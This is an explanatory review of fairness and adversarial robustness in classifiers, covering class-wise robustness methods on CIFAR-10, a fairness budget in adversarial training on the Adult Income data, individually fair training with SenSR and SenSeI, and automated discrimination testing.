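Sun and colleagues say that Fair Robust Learning evens out robustness by making the better classes worse, which lowers both clean and robust accuracy. Their figures support only part of this. With an allowance of 7 points, average clean error rose from 13.43% to 15.10%. They write that average robust error also rose, by 1.64 points, but in their table it fell by exactly that amount, from 52.90% to 51.26%. With an allowance of 5 points, average robust error rose by 0.65 points.

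The developers' own results on CIFAR-10 look favourable for every method. Each cell gives the baseline first, then the new method:

| Method | Baseline | Attack | Average clean | Average robust | Weakest class, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair Robust Learning | PGD training | PGD | 84.5% → 83.0% | 43.6% → 47.3% | 17.3% → 30.5% |
| Balance Adversarial Training | PGD training | PGD | 86.6% → 87.1% | 47.1% → 55.5% | 18.8% → 29.7% |
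| CFA | TRADES | AutoAttack | 82.3% → 80.4% | 48.3% → 50.1% | 21.7% → 26.5% |
| FAIR-TAT | TRADES | AutoAttack | 81.9% → 81.7% | 49.8% → 48.6% | 18.7% → 20.8% |

These rows aren't comparable enough to rank the methods. All the networks are similar small ResNets, but some results use PGD, a weaker test than AutoAttack, and the baselines and choice of epoch also differ. Wei and colleagues report CFA at its best epoch, where the weakest class reaches 26.5%. At the end of training, the point at which FAIR-TAT's results are reported, it reaches 21.5%. Results for the same method can also differ widely between research groups. Xu and colleagues measured 30.5% for the weakest class under Fair Robust Learning with a 5-point allowance, while Sun and colleagues measured 19.4%, also with PGD.

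Whether Fair Robust Learning appears to level down also depends on the baseline. It has higher average robust accuracy than PGD training in Xu and colleagues' results, but it takes its treatment of boundary error from TRADES. In the same tests, TRADES with β = 6 averaged 50.7%, 3.4 points more than Fair Robust Learning, and reached 22.4% on its weakest class.

Lee and colleagues ran a fairer comparison. They tested five methods with Adaptive Auto Attack, another strong combined attack, at a budget of 8/255, and matched each method with a TRADES network trained on a similar schedule. The last column follows from the others. CIFAR-10 has ten classes of equal size, so the average and the weakest class together determine how much the other nine changed:

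| Method | Average clean | Average robust | Weakest class, robust | Other nine classes, average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair Robust Learning | 81.90% → 82.97% | 48.80% → 44.68% | 20.50% → 25.84% | −5.2 points |
| Balance Adversarial Training | 83.50% → 87.16% | 49.53% → 45.89% | 20.93% → 17.82% | −3.7 points |
| CFA | 84.08% → 79.81% | 48.91% → 50.78% | 20.42% → 27.62% | +1.3 points |
| WAT | 82.30% → 80.97% | 48.87% → 46.30% | 21.52% → 28.55% | −3.6 points |
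| DAFA | 82.04% → 81.63% | 49.80% → 49.05% | 21.31% → 30.53% | −1.9 points |

If a different class became the weakest, the original one gained more than the table shows and the other nine did slightly worse.

Sun and colleagues' criticism holds up in this test. Under Fair Robust Learning, the weakest class gained about five points, but the other nine lost about five points each on average. This isn't pure levelling down, because the weakest class improved, but the losses are large for a gain in one class. WAT produced a larger gain with smaller losses.

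Their own method did worse, since the weakest class lost three points. Lee and colleagues' results for TRADES with different values of β may explain this. At β = 1, TRADES has 87.8% clean accuracy, 43.7% robust accuracy and 16.0% for the weakest class. At β = 3, it has 85.0%, 48.6% and 21.1%. Balance Adversarial Training scores between these two settings on all three measures, so a developer could probably get a similar network by lowering β in TRADES. The method's good results under PGD may partly reflect gradient masking, because it pushes predictions towards equal probabilities. Tian and colleagues had found that PGD overestimates the robustness of networks with nearly equal probabilities.

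DAFA gave the weakest class the largest gain, but the other classes lost about two points each. Those losses should fall mainly on animals such as dogs, which are not very robust themselves. CFA was the only one of the five methods to raise the average, so levelling down can't explain its result. Much of that rise came from averaging parameters, though. TRADES with ordinary parameter averaging reached an average of 50.62%, but only 22.16% on its weakest class. CFA also lowered clean accuracy by more than four points overall and by two points for the weakest class.

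None of these methods brings the weakest class near the average. Even with DAFA, the gap is 18.5 points. On CIFAR-100, DAFA raised accuracy on the weakest class from 1.3% to 2.3%, or about one more correct answer among that class's 100 test images.

### Auditing a finished model without attacks

GF-Score, which Shah and colleagues released in April 2026, measures the gap in protection between classes in a trained model and doesn't change the training. It needs one forward pass per image, while 20 steps of PGD take about as much computation as 40 forward passes.

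A class's score is the average of the lower bounds for its images, so it doesn't guarantee that any particular image is safe. Suppose a network gives one cat image 0.9 for "cat" and 0.1 for "dog", and misclassifies another. The margins between "cat" and the highest-scoring wrong class are 0.8 and 0, since a mistake counts as zero, and they average 0.4. A network that gives both images 0.7 for "cat" and 0.3 for "dog" also averages 0.4, but it classifies both correctly.

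GF-Score gives cats and dogs low scores, which matches the results of direct attacks. But it would be less reliable for judging the methods in this section, because some of them directly change the network's confidence. For example, softer labels for cars lower its confidence in cars, which could shrink the measured gap between cars and cats even if cars were just as hard to attack as before.

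## Effects on men and women in an income classifier

*Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* (Rivas and Frank, 2026) tested how adversarial training affects the difference between men and women in a model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Men and women can each receive either prediction, unlike cats and cars, which are themselves classes that a classifier predicts. The study used Adult Income, a standard dataset drawn from the 1994 US census, and kept the 45,222 records with no missing values.

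A person's sex is not an input to the models. Rivas and Frank use it only to compare results for the two groups and, in some runs, to control the gap between them during training. A model can still infer sex from other fields, such as the relationship field, whose values include "husband" and "wife".

### What the attacker may change

The attacker may alter six numerical fields: age, years of education, weekly working hours, capital gains, capital losses, and a census weight that estimates how many people the record represents. The other fields, such as occupation and marital status, stay fixed. Rivas and Frank measure changes in standard deviations. If ages have a standard deviation of 13 years, for example, a perturbation budget of 0.3 lets the attacker change an age by about four years. The altered records may be inconsistent, because an attack can change the number of years of education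 without changing the category "Bachelors".

Rivas and Frank trained two kinds of model, logistic regression and a neural network with one hidden layer of 64 units. They trained each version three times with different random seeds. Each seed changed how the records were split (60% for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing) and the network's initial weights. The figures below are averages over the three seeds.

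Only about a quarter of the people in the data earn more than $50,000, so a model that classified everyone as a low earner would be right about 75% of the time. Rivas and Frank therefore report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of high earners and the share of low earners classified correctly, on which such a model would score 50%.

### Two measures of group fairness

The demographic parity difference compares how often the model predicts a high income for each group, whatever people really earn. The equal opportunity difference makes the same comparison among high earners only, so it compares true positive rates:

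$$\text{DPD} = \Pr[\text{predicted high} \mid \text{man}] - \Pr[\text{predicted high} \mid \text{woman}]$$

$$\text{EOpp} = \Pr[\text{predicted high} \mid \text{man, high earner}] - \Pr[\text{predicted high} \mid \text{woman, high earner}]$$

A positive difference means that men have the higher rate. With ordinary training, the network predicts a high income for 27.56% of men and 8.92% of women, a parity difference of 18.64 percentage points. It correctly classifies 65.16% of high-earning men and 57.17% of high-earning women, an equal opportunity difference of 7.99 points.

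The reported rates imply that about 31% of the men in the data and 11% of the women are high earners. A model that made no mistakes would therefore have an equal opportunity difference of zero but a demographic parity difference of about 20 points, slightly more than the network has. Demographic parity on this dataset requires predictions not to reproduce the existing income gap, so a model can achieve it only by making some mistakes.

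### Adversarial training stops the gap from growing

Rivas and Frank attacked every model with ten steps of PGD. At a budget of 0.3, the results were:

| Model and training | Balanced accuracy, clean | Balanced accuracy, attacked | Parity difference, clean | Parity difference, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network, ordinary | 78.27% | 62.75% | 18.64 points | 24.22 points |
| Network, PGD | 77.53% | 74.20% | 18.30 points | 18.89 points |
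| Logistic regression, ordinary | 76.45% | 64.12% | 18.95 points | 23.85 points |
| Logistic regression, PGD | 74.02% | 71.88% | 18.48 points | 19.18 points |

The attack widens the parity difference, although it isn't designed to. On the ordinary network, it raises the false positive rate (the share of low earners wrongly labelled as high earners, calculated here from the true positive rate and the balanced accuracy) from 10% to 33% for men but only from 3% to 10% for women. Far more low-earning men than low-earning women are close enough to the threshold for a small change to push them over it. The attack also makes the network miss more high earners of both sexes, but there are fewer high earners than low earners, so these misses affect the parity difference less than the extra false positives among men.

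PGD training prevents most of the increase in parity difference that the attack causes. The attack adds 5.6 points for the ordinary network and only 0.6 points for the PGD-trained one. On clean records, however, PGD training barely changes the difference, which falls from 18.64 to 18.30 points. This is expected, because the training objective does not refer to men and women, and a model whose predictions stay the same under attack keeps any gap they already had.

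### The fairness budget

To reduce the original gap as well, Rivas and Frank add a limit to adversarial training. They compare the average probability of a high income that the model gives to men with the average it gives to women, both on attacked records, and require that the square of the difference stay within a fairness budget τ:

$$g = \big(\bar p_{\text{men}} - \bar p_{\text{women}}\big)^2 - \tau \le 0$$

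The middle setting, τ = 0.015, allows a difference of √0.015, or 12.2 percentage points. Training then minimises

$$L_{\text{adv}} + \lambda\, g + \frac{\mu}{2}\max(g, 0)^2$$

where L_adv is the loss on attacked records. The weights λ and μ start at 0 and 1, and the program updates them after every epoch. It adds g to λ, without letting λ go below zero. It doubles μ if the model is still over budget and the excess hasn't shrunk to a quarter or less of what it was an epoch earlier.

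Suppose the average probabilities are 0.30 for men and 0.10 for women after the first epoch. The squared difference, 0.04, exceeds the budget by 0.025, so λ rises to 0.025. After the second epoch the difference is 0.19, and its square exceeds the budget by 0.0211. λ rises to 0.0461, and μ doubles to 2 because the excess has hardly shrunk. If the difference later falls to 0.10, the model is within budget, with g = −0.005, so the μ penalty disappears and λ falls slightly. The method therefore adjusts the penalty to how hard the budget is to meet, whereas a fixed penalty would need tuning by hand.

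The limit applies to average probabilities, not to the final yes-or-no answers. In principle the two can come far apart. If a model gave every man a probability of 0.51 and every woman 0.49, the averages would differ by two points and the answers by 100. Here the answers followed the probabilities fairly well. These are the results for the network under attack at 0.3:

| Fairness budget τ | Allowed difference in average probability | Balanced accuracy | Parity difference | Equal opportunity difference |
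|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 74.20% | 18.89 points | +9.87 points |
| 0.025 | 15.8 points | 73.07% | 14.81 points | +1.75 points |
| 0.020 | 14.1 points | 72.11% | 12.18 points | −3.34 points |
| 0.015 | 12.2 points | 71.09% | 9.59 points | −9.79 points |
| 0.010 | 10.0 points | 69.89% | 7.27 points | −14.33 points |
| 0.005 | 7.1 points | 66.95% | 2.91 points | −22.50 points |

At the middle setting, the parity difference is about half of what PGD training leaves, and balanced accuracy is three points lower. The network is still more than eight points better under attack than the ordinary one. But the equal opportunity difference has changed sign, so the network now misses more of the high-earning men than of the high-earning women. At the tightest setting, this gap is more than twice as large as the earlier gap against women.

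*Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (Cresswell, 2025) reviews evidence that fairness measures can make a model easier to attack by moving its decision boundary closer to the data. Here, the attack overturned 3.03% of the network's correct predictions with the middle fairness budget and 3.30% without it, so the budget did not make the network easier to attack. Adversarial training may have counteracted the effect.

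### Why the equal opportunity difference changes sign

A little algebra connects the two measures. Let π be the share of high earners in a group, TPR the true positive rate and FPR the false positive rate. The model predicts a high income for some of the high earners and some of the low earners, so the overall rate of positive predictions in a group is

$$\text{PPR} = \pi\,\text{TPR} + (1-\pi)\,\text{FPR}$$

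Subtracting the women's rate (w) from the men's (m) gives the parity difference. If one then adds and subtracts π_m TPR_w and (1 − π_m) FPR_w, the terms sort themselves into three groups:

$$\text{DPD} = \pi_m\,\text{EOpp} + (1-\pi_m)(\text{FPR}_m - \text{FPR}_w) + (\pi_m - \pi_w)(\text{TPR}_w - \text{FPR}_w)$$

For the network on clean records, the terms come to:

| Source of the parity difference | PGD training | With fairness budget 0.015 |
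|---|---|---|
| Unequal true positive rates | 2.74 points | −2.73 points |
| Unequal false positive rates | 5.15 points | 1.37 points |
| Unequal shares of high earners | 10.41 points | 11.40 points |
| Total | 18.30 points | 10.04 points |

The last source is the 20-point difference in actual incomes multiplied by how well the model tells high-earning women from low-earning women, so it shrinks only if the model gets worse at telling them apart. As long as this source stays near 11 points, the total can fall below 11 only if the other two sources sum to less than zero. For that to happen, the model must recognise a larger share of high-earning women than of high-earning men, wrongly classify a larger share of low-earning women than of low-earning men as high earners, or both. In this network, the true positive rate became higher for women than for men.

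Rivas and Frank state that if men's true positive rate starts e higher than women's, the gap reverses exactly when the women's rate rises by more than e relative to the men's. In the network, the men's rate started 8.74 points higher. The fairness budget raised the women's rate by 6.23 points and lowered the men's by 11.20, a relative shift of 17.43 that left women ahead by about 8.7 points.

They also prove that demographic parity alone does not limit the equal opportunity difference. If half of each group are high earners, a model that classifies every high-earning man and every low-earning woman as a high earner, and no one else, gives a positive prediction to exactly half of each group. Its parity difference is zero, but its equal opportunity difference is 100 points.

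### Levelling down

The group rates also reveal who gained and who lost. On clean records, the changes from PGD training to PGD training with the middle fairness budget were:

| Network | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted to be high earners | 26.74% → 20.30% | 8.44% → 10.26% |
| High earners recognised | 63.45% → 52.25% | 54.72% → 60.95% |
| Low earners wrongly labelled as high | 10.0% → 5.7% | 2.5% → 3.7% |

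Nearly four-fifths of the reduction in the parity difference came from fewer positive predictions for men. In logistic regression it was about nine-tenths.

The imbalance is even larger when counted in people, because men make up 67% of the dataset, as *Data Decisions and Theoretical Implications when Adversarially Learning Fair Representations* (2017) notes. Among 1,000 people, the fairness budget removes a correct "high" prediction from about 24 high-earning men and gives one to about two high-earning women. It also corrects about 20 false positives among men and adds about four among women. If a positive prediction led to a loan offer, about 24 qualified men would lose the offer and about two qualified women would gain one. Whether this is an acceptable way to close the gap depends on what the prediction is for, so it can't be decided from a single parity figure.

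Adversarial training can also reduce disparities without levelling down. *Ethical Adversaries* (2020) combined adversarial examples with adversarial debiasing, in which a second network is trained to predict the protected attribute. On a German credit dataset, the method moved towards parity by raising the disadvantaged group's chances of getting a loan.

### Limits of the experiment

The training attack took ten steps of 0.01 from the original record, so it could change a field by at most 0.10, a third of the 0.3 allowed. The models still performed well when tested at 0.3, but a training attack that could use the full budget might have produced different accuracy and group gaps. The strength of the test attack is less of a concern for logistic regression, where a single FGSM step already finds the worst change. For the PGD-trained network, ten steps from one random start is a modest test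 by the standards of image research.

Three seeds are enough to show that a tight fairness budget reverses the equal opportunity difference on average, but too few to show at which budget the reversal happens. At the middle setting, all three networks favoured women under attack. For logistic regression, the average was −2.74 points with a standard deviation of 5.09, and one of the three models still favoured men.

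The most important omission is a model with the fairness budget but without adversarial training. Without that comparison, readers can't tell whether adversarial training increases or reduces the performance lost to achieving parity, or whether it affects the reversal. The algebra holds for any classifier, so a reversal would probably occur in ordinary training too.

Rivas and Frank's attack was not designed to make the model unfair, but other studies have examined attacks that are. *To be Robust and to be Fair* (2023) tests fair adversarial training on Adult Income and three other datasets against attacks on both group fairness and accuracy. Zeng, Yue and colleagues (2023), in *On Adversarial Robustness of Demographic Fairness in Face Attribute Recognition*, designed an attack on the fairness of face classifiers and a training method to resist it. A model whose parity difference stays stable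 under Rivas and Frank's attack might not withstand an attack that targets fairness.

### An earlier study that found harm

Five years earlier, *Adversarial Training Negatively Affects Fairness* (2021), by Rivas and Korn Sooksatra, had reached a more negative conclusion on the same dataset. According to Rivas and Frank's summary, it found that adversarial training can increase a measure of unfairness based on equalised odds, which requires both groups to have the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate. In *Keynote*, the abstract of a later talk, Rivas wrote more generally that adversarial training "decreases fairness scores".

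Much of the disagreement probably comes from the choice of measure, because the newer experiment contains a version of the older result. These are the figures for logistic regression on clean records:

| Logistic regression, clean records | Ordinary training | PGD training |
|---|---|---|
| High-earning men recognised | 61.62% | 57.55% |
| High-earning women recognised | 49.41% | 40.22% |
| Equal opportunity difference | 12.21 points | 17.32 points |
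| Difference in false positive rates | 8.2 points | 7.9 points |
| Parity difference | 18.95 points | 18.48 points |

Adversarial training lowered the share of high earners the model correctly identified by nine percentage points among women and four among men. The model became less fair by equalised odds but very slightly fairer by demographic parity. The drop among high-earning women has little effect on the parity difference because only 11% of women are high earners, so it lowers the women's overall rate of positive predictions by about one point. In the network, the equalised odds difference rose much less, from 7.99 to 8.74 points.

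Fairness results also depend on whether the records are clean or attacked. Under attack at 0.3, the equal opportunity difference was larger with PGD training than with ordinary training for both models and all three seeds. Yet PGD training also improved the recognition of high earners of both sexes. In the network, it raised the share recognised under attack from 50% to 59% for men and from 44% to 49% for women, while the difference in false positive rates fell from 23 points to 10. One could fairly describe these results as an improvement for everyone, a wider gap in opportunity or a narrower gap in false positive rates.

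"Adversarial training" can also refer to different procedures. Rivas and Frank tried training on a fixed set of adversarial examples made in advance against an ordinary model, instead of generating new ones as the model changed. The network's balanced accuracy under attack at 0.3 was then 4.45%, far worse than with no adversarial training. Conclusions about fairness from one procedure may not apply to another.

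Methods that add something to adversarial training or change its purpose have produced more favourable results. *Ethical Adversaries* reports the highest predictive performance on Adult Income of the fairness-constrained models it compared, but its method also uses a debiasing network, so it is hard to tell how much the adversarial examples contributed. *Fast & Fair* (2024) used adversarial training to make models fairer, and improved fairness on several datasets with a linear model.

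### Groups that are easier to attack

A model can treat two groups alike on clean inputs and still leave one more exposed to attack. Nanda, Dooley and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness Through Robustness*, call this robustness bias. They illustrate it with a classifier that labels every point correctly, but whose boundary is so close to one group that a small attack can change the predictions for 70% of that group and 30% of the other. Moving the boundary lowers the 70% to 30% and keeps accuracy at 100%. The original and adjusted classifiers have the same demographic parity and equal opportunity.

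To measure the bias, Nanda and colleagues estimate the share of each group that the model classifies correctly and that lies farther than a given distance from the boundary. An attack gives an upper bound on the distance, since the boundary can't be farther away than the nearest adversarial example found. Randomised smoothing, the voting defence mentioned earlier, gives a lower bound. They checked both methods on logistic regression, where the exact distance is easy to compute. The attacks matched the exact calculation on whether a group was more or less robust than the rest in 125 of 151 cases, and smoothing matched it in 101, so smoothing is less dependable.

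Nanda and colleagues then audited networks that predict a person's age group from a photograph in UTKFace, a collection of labelled faces. They regard the task as flawed and use it only to demonstrate the problem. In every network, predictions were less robust for Black people and people aged 40 to 60 than for others, and more robust for Asian people and children under 15. For people aged 15 to 25 and over 60, the direction of the difference varied by network. They conclude that both the data and the learned boundary contribute to these differences. Networks pretrained on ImageNet showed some of the differences after a single epoch on faces, so part of the bias came from the earlier training.

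These networks had only ordinary training, so the audit is no evidence that adversarial training causes the bias. Rivas and Frank's network had a strong robustness bias against men even with ordinary training. The attack at 0.3 overturned 24.2% of its correct predictions for men and 8.6% of those for women. After PGD training, the figures were 4.2% and 1.6%. Both groups were much better protected and the gap shrank from about 16 points to three, but the attack still succeeded between two and three times as often for men as for women.

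Which group is more exposed depends on where its members lie relative to the boundary, which is not consistently linked to social disadvantage. In the income data, the exposed group is the one with more high earners and more people near the threshold. In face data, it has often been a group that also fared badly in other audits. AI4Europe's *Subgroup-Robustness* describes a study of variational autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then reconstruct it, in which attacks caused more misclassification of older women than of other groups. The study considered a shortage of training images as one possible cause. Dooley, in *Expanding Robustness in Responsible AI for Novel Bias Mitigation*, also found biases in how well face detection systems cope with common natural noise, which affects people even when no one attacks the system.

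## Training a model to ignore changes in sex and race

Bertrand and Mullainathan tested whether employers in Boston and Chicago responded differently to a résumé depending on whether the name on it was common among white or Black Americans. Résumés with white-sounding names got 50% more calls for interviews, as Yurochkin and Sun (2020) recount in *SENSEI*.

A program can run the same test on a model and search for the pairs whose members the model treats most differently. Developers can then train the model on those pairs. This is adversarial training with an unusual threat model, because the permitted changes can be any size as long as they shouldn't affect the model's output.

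### Individual fairness in formal terms

Dwork and colleagues gave the standard definition in 2011. A model f is individually fair if, for any two people x and x′,

$$D\big(f(x), f(x')\big) \le K\, d(x, x')$$

Here D measures how much the two outputs differ, d measures how much the two people differ in respects relevant to the task, and K is a constant. If K is 2 and d is 0.1 for two loan applicants, their predicted chances of repaying may differ by at most 0.2. If d is 0, they must get the same prediction.

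The moral judgments in the definition all lie in the choice of the fair distance d. If d ignores sex, race and name, two people who differ only in those have a distance of 0. For years most researchers considered the definition impractical, because for most tasks nobody agreed on a distance.

### Sensitive Subspace Robustness

Yurochkin, Bower and Sun (2019), in *Training Individually Fair ML Models with Sensitive Subspace Robustness*, learn the distance from data. Their method, SenSR, first finds the directions in the data that carry sex or race. If the records include each person's sex, a simple classifier can learn to predict it from the other features. The classifier's weights form a direction, and moving a record along it makes the record look more like a man's or a woman's. If the records lack the attribute, the developer can supply examples that should count as equal, such as a list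 of first names, and compute the main directions in which they vary.

Movement along these directions is then free. For a single direction v of length 1, the fair distance is

$$d(x,x')^2 = \lVert x-x' \rVert^2 - \big(v\cdot(x-x')\big)^2$$

The first term is the ordinary squared distance, and the second subtracts the part that lies along v. With several directions, the formula subtracts the part that lies along any of them.

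The training objective has the same min-max form as ordinary adversarial training, but the budget covers the whole dataset:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{P:\,W(P,P_n)\le\varepsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[L(\theta,x,y)\big]$$

P_n is the training data and P is an altered version of it with the same labels. W is the average squared fair distance that the records have to move to turn one into the other. An attacker could therefore move one record a long way and leave the others alone. In practice, the program puts a price λ on distance and repeats four steps:

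1. Take a batch of training records.
2. For each record x, search for the altered record x′ that makes L(θ, x′, y) − λ d(x, x′)² as large as possible.
3. Raise λ if the batch moved farther on average than ε allows, and lower it if the batch moved less.
4. Update the parameters to lower the loss on the altered records, with their original labels.

An example with two features shows what this does to a model. Suppose a lender scores applicants on skill and on a second feature that runs from −1 for typical women to +1 for typical men. The model's score is skill + 2 × second feature, and the logistic function converts it into a probability of repayment. A typical man with a skill of 1 has a score of 3 and a probability of 0.95. He repaid, so the loss is only 0.05.

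The second feature is the sensitive direction, so the search can move it from +1 to −1 without adding any distance. The score falls to −1, the probability to 0.27, and the loss rises to 1.31. Lowering his skill would raise the loss further, but it would also add distance, which is penalized. If λ is 2, the best trade-off is to lower skill by about 0.19, which brings the loss to 1.46.

The program now trains on this altered record, still labelled "repaid". One gradient step of size 1 changes the weights from 1 and 2 to about 1.62 and 1.23. The probability for a man with a skill of 1 stays at about 0.95, while the probability for a woman with the same skill rises from 0.27 to 0.60. Ordinary training on the original record would have raised both weights slightly.

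Yurochkin and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the method finds an individually fair model if some network of the chosen type is both fair and accurate. The guarantee weakens as the learned distance gets further from the correct one. Like the theory of ordinary adversarial training, the proof depends on the search finding the true worst case.

### Sentiment scores for names

Yurochkin and colleagues first tested SenSR on a network that rates words as positive or negative. The network learned from a list of words such as "smart" and "anxiety", each represented by 300 numbers that summarise how people use the word. The list contained no names, but the network still tended to rate white names as positive and Black names as negative.

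For SenSR, they computed 50 sensitive directions from about 11,000 baby names popular in New York City. They compared the average scores of 49 names typical of white Americans and 45 typical of Black Americans, all taken from a published study of bias. Of these 94 names, 32 were also among the baby names. To check whether the effect extended beyond names, they compared the sentences "Let's go get Italian food" and "Let's go get Mexican food".

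| Training | Accuracy | Race gap | Gender gap | Cuisine gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95% | 7.01 | 5.59 | 4.10 |
| Robust training with an ordinary distance | 94% | 3.88 | 1.42 | 1.33 |
| Sensitive directions deleted from the inputs | 94% | 1.00 | 1.99 | 1.70 |
| SenSR, directions from baby names | 94% | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| SenSR, directions from the test names | 93% | 0.11 | 0.04 | 1.11 |

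The gaps are differences in the network's raw scores. Training for general robustness already narrows them, but the fair distance removes most of what is left and lowers accuracy by about a point. In the last row, the developers took the sensitive directions from the same names used in the test. The name gaps almost vanished, but the cuisine gap was nearly five times as large as when the directions came from the baby names. Yurochkin and colleagues call this fairness over-fitting, and an audit that reuses the examples from training would miss it.

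### Penalising changed outputs

SenSR searches for a high loss, which isn't quite the same as unequal treatment. Suppose the right answer for some applicant is "yes". One network gives "yes" a probability of 0.3 for both the applicant and a twin who differs only in sex. Another gives it 0.9 for the applicant and 0.6 for the twin. The worst loss is 1.20 for the first network and 0.51 for the second, so training with SenSR favors the second, although only the first treats the twins alike.

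SenSeI, the method of Yurochkin and Sun, separates the two aims:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\big[L(\theta,x,y)\big] + \rho\, \max_{x'}\ \mathbb{E}\big[D\big(f(x), f(x')\big)\big] \quad\text{with}\quad \mathbb{E}\big[d(x,x')\big]\le\varepsilon$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on unaltered records. The second penalises the largest average change in output that a search can find by moving records a short fair distance. SenSeI is therefore to SenSR roughly what TRADES is to plain PGD training. If D is the difference in probability and ρ is 5, the equal network in the example has a total of 1.20, which is lower than the unequal network's 0.11 + 5 × 0.3 = 1.61. If ρ is 1, the unequal network has the lower total, at 0.41. The penalty would be useless on its own, because a network that gives everyone the same answer incurs no penalty.

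Yurochkin and Sun tested both methods on a classifier for toxic comments. They replaced identity words in test comments, for example changing "Some people are gay" to "Some people are straight", and measured how often the decision stayed the same across all 50 replacements. The ordinary classifier was consistent on 62.1% of comments, SenSR on 72.9% and SenSeI on 77.3%. A simpler method that swaps identity words at random during training reached 76.3%. Results varied by four or five points between runs, so this is weak evidence that the search beats random swaps. Balanced accuracy fell from 80.7% with the ordinary classifier to 79.4% with SenSR and 79.1% with SenSeI.

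On another task, SenSeI improved fairness without lowering accuracy. The classifier had to guess a person's occupation, out of 28, from a short biography, and the test swapped "he" and "she". SenSeI raised consistency from 94.2% to 97.7%, while balanced accuracy stayed at about 84%. Yurochkin and Sun suggest that ignoring gender helped the classifier avoid misleading associations between gender and occupation.

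### Results on the income task

Both methods were less accurate on Adult Income, the census data from the previous section. The networks received sex and race as inputs here. The directions SenSR ignored were the sex field, the race field, and one learned by predicting sex from everything else. Yurochkin and colleagues measured consistency by copying each test record and altering the copies. One measure swapped "husband" and "wife", and the other used all four combinations of sex and race (recorded as white or non-white).

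| Training | Balanced accuracy | Same answer for husband and wife | Same answer for all sexes and races | Gender gap | Race gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.9% | 84.8% | 86.5% | 17.9 points | 8.9 points |
| Sensitive directions deleted | 82.7% | 86.8% | 100% | 14.5 points | 6.4 points |
| Adversarial debiasing | 81.5% | 80.7% | 84.1% | 8.2 points | 7.0 points |
| SenSR | 78.9% | 93.4% | 98.4% | 6.8 points | 5.5 points |
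| SenSeI, ρ = 40 | 76.8% | 94.5% | 96.3% | 4.3 points | 5.4 points |

The group gaps combine the differences between groups in how often the network correctly recognises high earners and low earners. The ordinary network changed its answer for about 15% of people when "husband" became "wife", and SenSR cut this to under 7%. Yurochkin and colleagues take this drop as a sign that the method generalises, because they hadn't named the husband and wife fields as sensitive. But those fields indicate a person's sex, so the direction learned by predicting sex probably weighted them heavily.

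SenSR lowered balanced accuracy by four points and SenSeI lowered it by six. SenSeI was also slightly less consistent than SenSR across sex and race, so it did better only on the other measures.

### Automated discrimination testing

Software engineers approach the same problem through testing. Their tools search for pairs of inputs that differ only in a protected attribute but get different answers from a trained model, and treat each pair as a bug. The tools cannot try every input. One census dataset with 19 features allows about 4 × 10¹⁵ different records, according to Du and Chen (2025) in *Causally Perturbed Fairness Testing*.

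Aequitas (2018) was an early system of this kind. According to the survey *Fairness Testing* (2022), it searches in two phases. In the global phase, Aequitas tries random records until it finds some that the model treats unequally. In the local phase, it makes small changes to the other attributes of those records, on the assumption that unfair cases lie close together. The developer can then add the records Aequitas found to the training data and retrain the model.

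Later tools kept this plan and improved the search. *Explanation-Guided Fairness Testing through Genetic Algorithm* (2022) introduced ExpGA and retrained models on discriminatory records equal in number to 10% of the original data. Accuracy on normal records hardly changed, and retraining removed the unequal treatment from more than 97% of the original discriminatory records. Those records were found before retraining, though, so a new search of the retrained model might still find others. Adversarial training avoids this problem by searching again before every update.

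Du and Chen use causal analysis to improve the search. Their program finds the feature that a protected attribute affects most on the way to the outcome, such as marital status in the case of age, and lets the two vary together. Adding it to six existing tools improved results in 93% of 1,296 combinations of tool, dataset, protected attribute, model and fairness measure. In one of the larger gains, a tool found 3,440 discriminatory records among 10,000, up from 3,020. Some of the gain may come from a looser definition of discrimination, because a pair of records can now differ in marital status as well as age.

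The newest evidence on retraining is discouraging. In *Fairness Invariants*, Akash, Kumar and colleagues (2026) retrained 12 Adult Income networks on the pairs found by each of three tools:

| Tool that found the pairs | Networks with fewer violations after retraining | Networks with more violations | Networks that stopped recognising high earners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Themis | 5 | 7 | 1 |
| ExpGA | 9 | 3 | 1 |
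| LIMI | 12 | 0 | 3 |

The last column counts networks whose F1 score fell to 0.00. A model's F1 score is zero when it identifies no high earners correctly. LIMI's two largest reductions, 85% and 83%, came from networks counted in that column.

The counts of violations also look doubtful. A network that classifies everyone as a low earner gives twins the same label, so it should have no violations. Yet four of the five collapsed networks have 11,208 or 11,209 violations. That is about the number of high earners in Adult Income, so the counts may include people whom the network misclassified. Some retrained networks collapsed whether or not these counts are right, which is reason enough to check accuracy after retraining.

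Akash and colleagues recommend leaving the network unchanged. Their program learns simple rules that describe where unequal answers occur, and sends anyone who fits a rule to a human reviewer. This lowered the number of violations on the Adult networks by 42% to 95%, according to the same doubtful count. For one network, it intercepted 3,062 violations and 1,323 harmless cases. The model itself is no fairer, and the result depends on what the reviewers decide.

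### Who chooses the distance

All these methods need someone to decide which differences shouldn't matter. Learning the distance from data makes this easier, but someone still has to choose which names count as equal, or decide that everything that helps to predict sex is suspect. In the income data, working hours may help to predict sex, but they are also a legitimate reason for a higher income. A direction learned by predicting sex may therefore include differences in working hours that the model should be allowed to use.

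It is even harder to decide whether a model should ignore age. Du and Chen illustrate a fairness bug with a 23-year-old whom a model predicts to earn less than $50,000, but who would get the opposite prediction at 33 with the same job and family situation. This difference could be illegal discrimination if a lender relied on it, but it could be accurate in a statistician's income estimates, since people often earn more as they get older.

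### What a change of sex or race would also change

Changing one field and holding the rest fixed can miss discrimination, because a protected attribute affects other features. Akash and colleagues test a small hiring program that doesn't use ethnicity, only years of experience and the rank of the applicant's college, where a lower number is better. It hires anyone from a college ranked 5 or better, and anyone else whose years of experience minus college rank is above −5. In the simulated population, members of one ethnic group attend colleges ranked five places worse.

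An applicant with 13 years of experience from a college ranked 16 scores 13 − 16 = −3, and the program hires them. If a tester changes only the applicant's ethnicity, the decision stays the same. But the same person born into the other group would have attended a college ranked 21, and the program would have rejected them with a score of 13 − 21 = −8. Among 30,000 simulated applicants, 2,250 get a different decision when the tester also adjusts the college.

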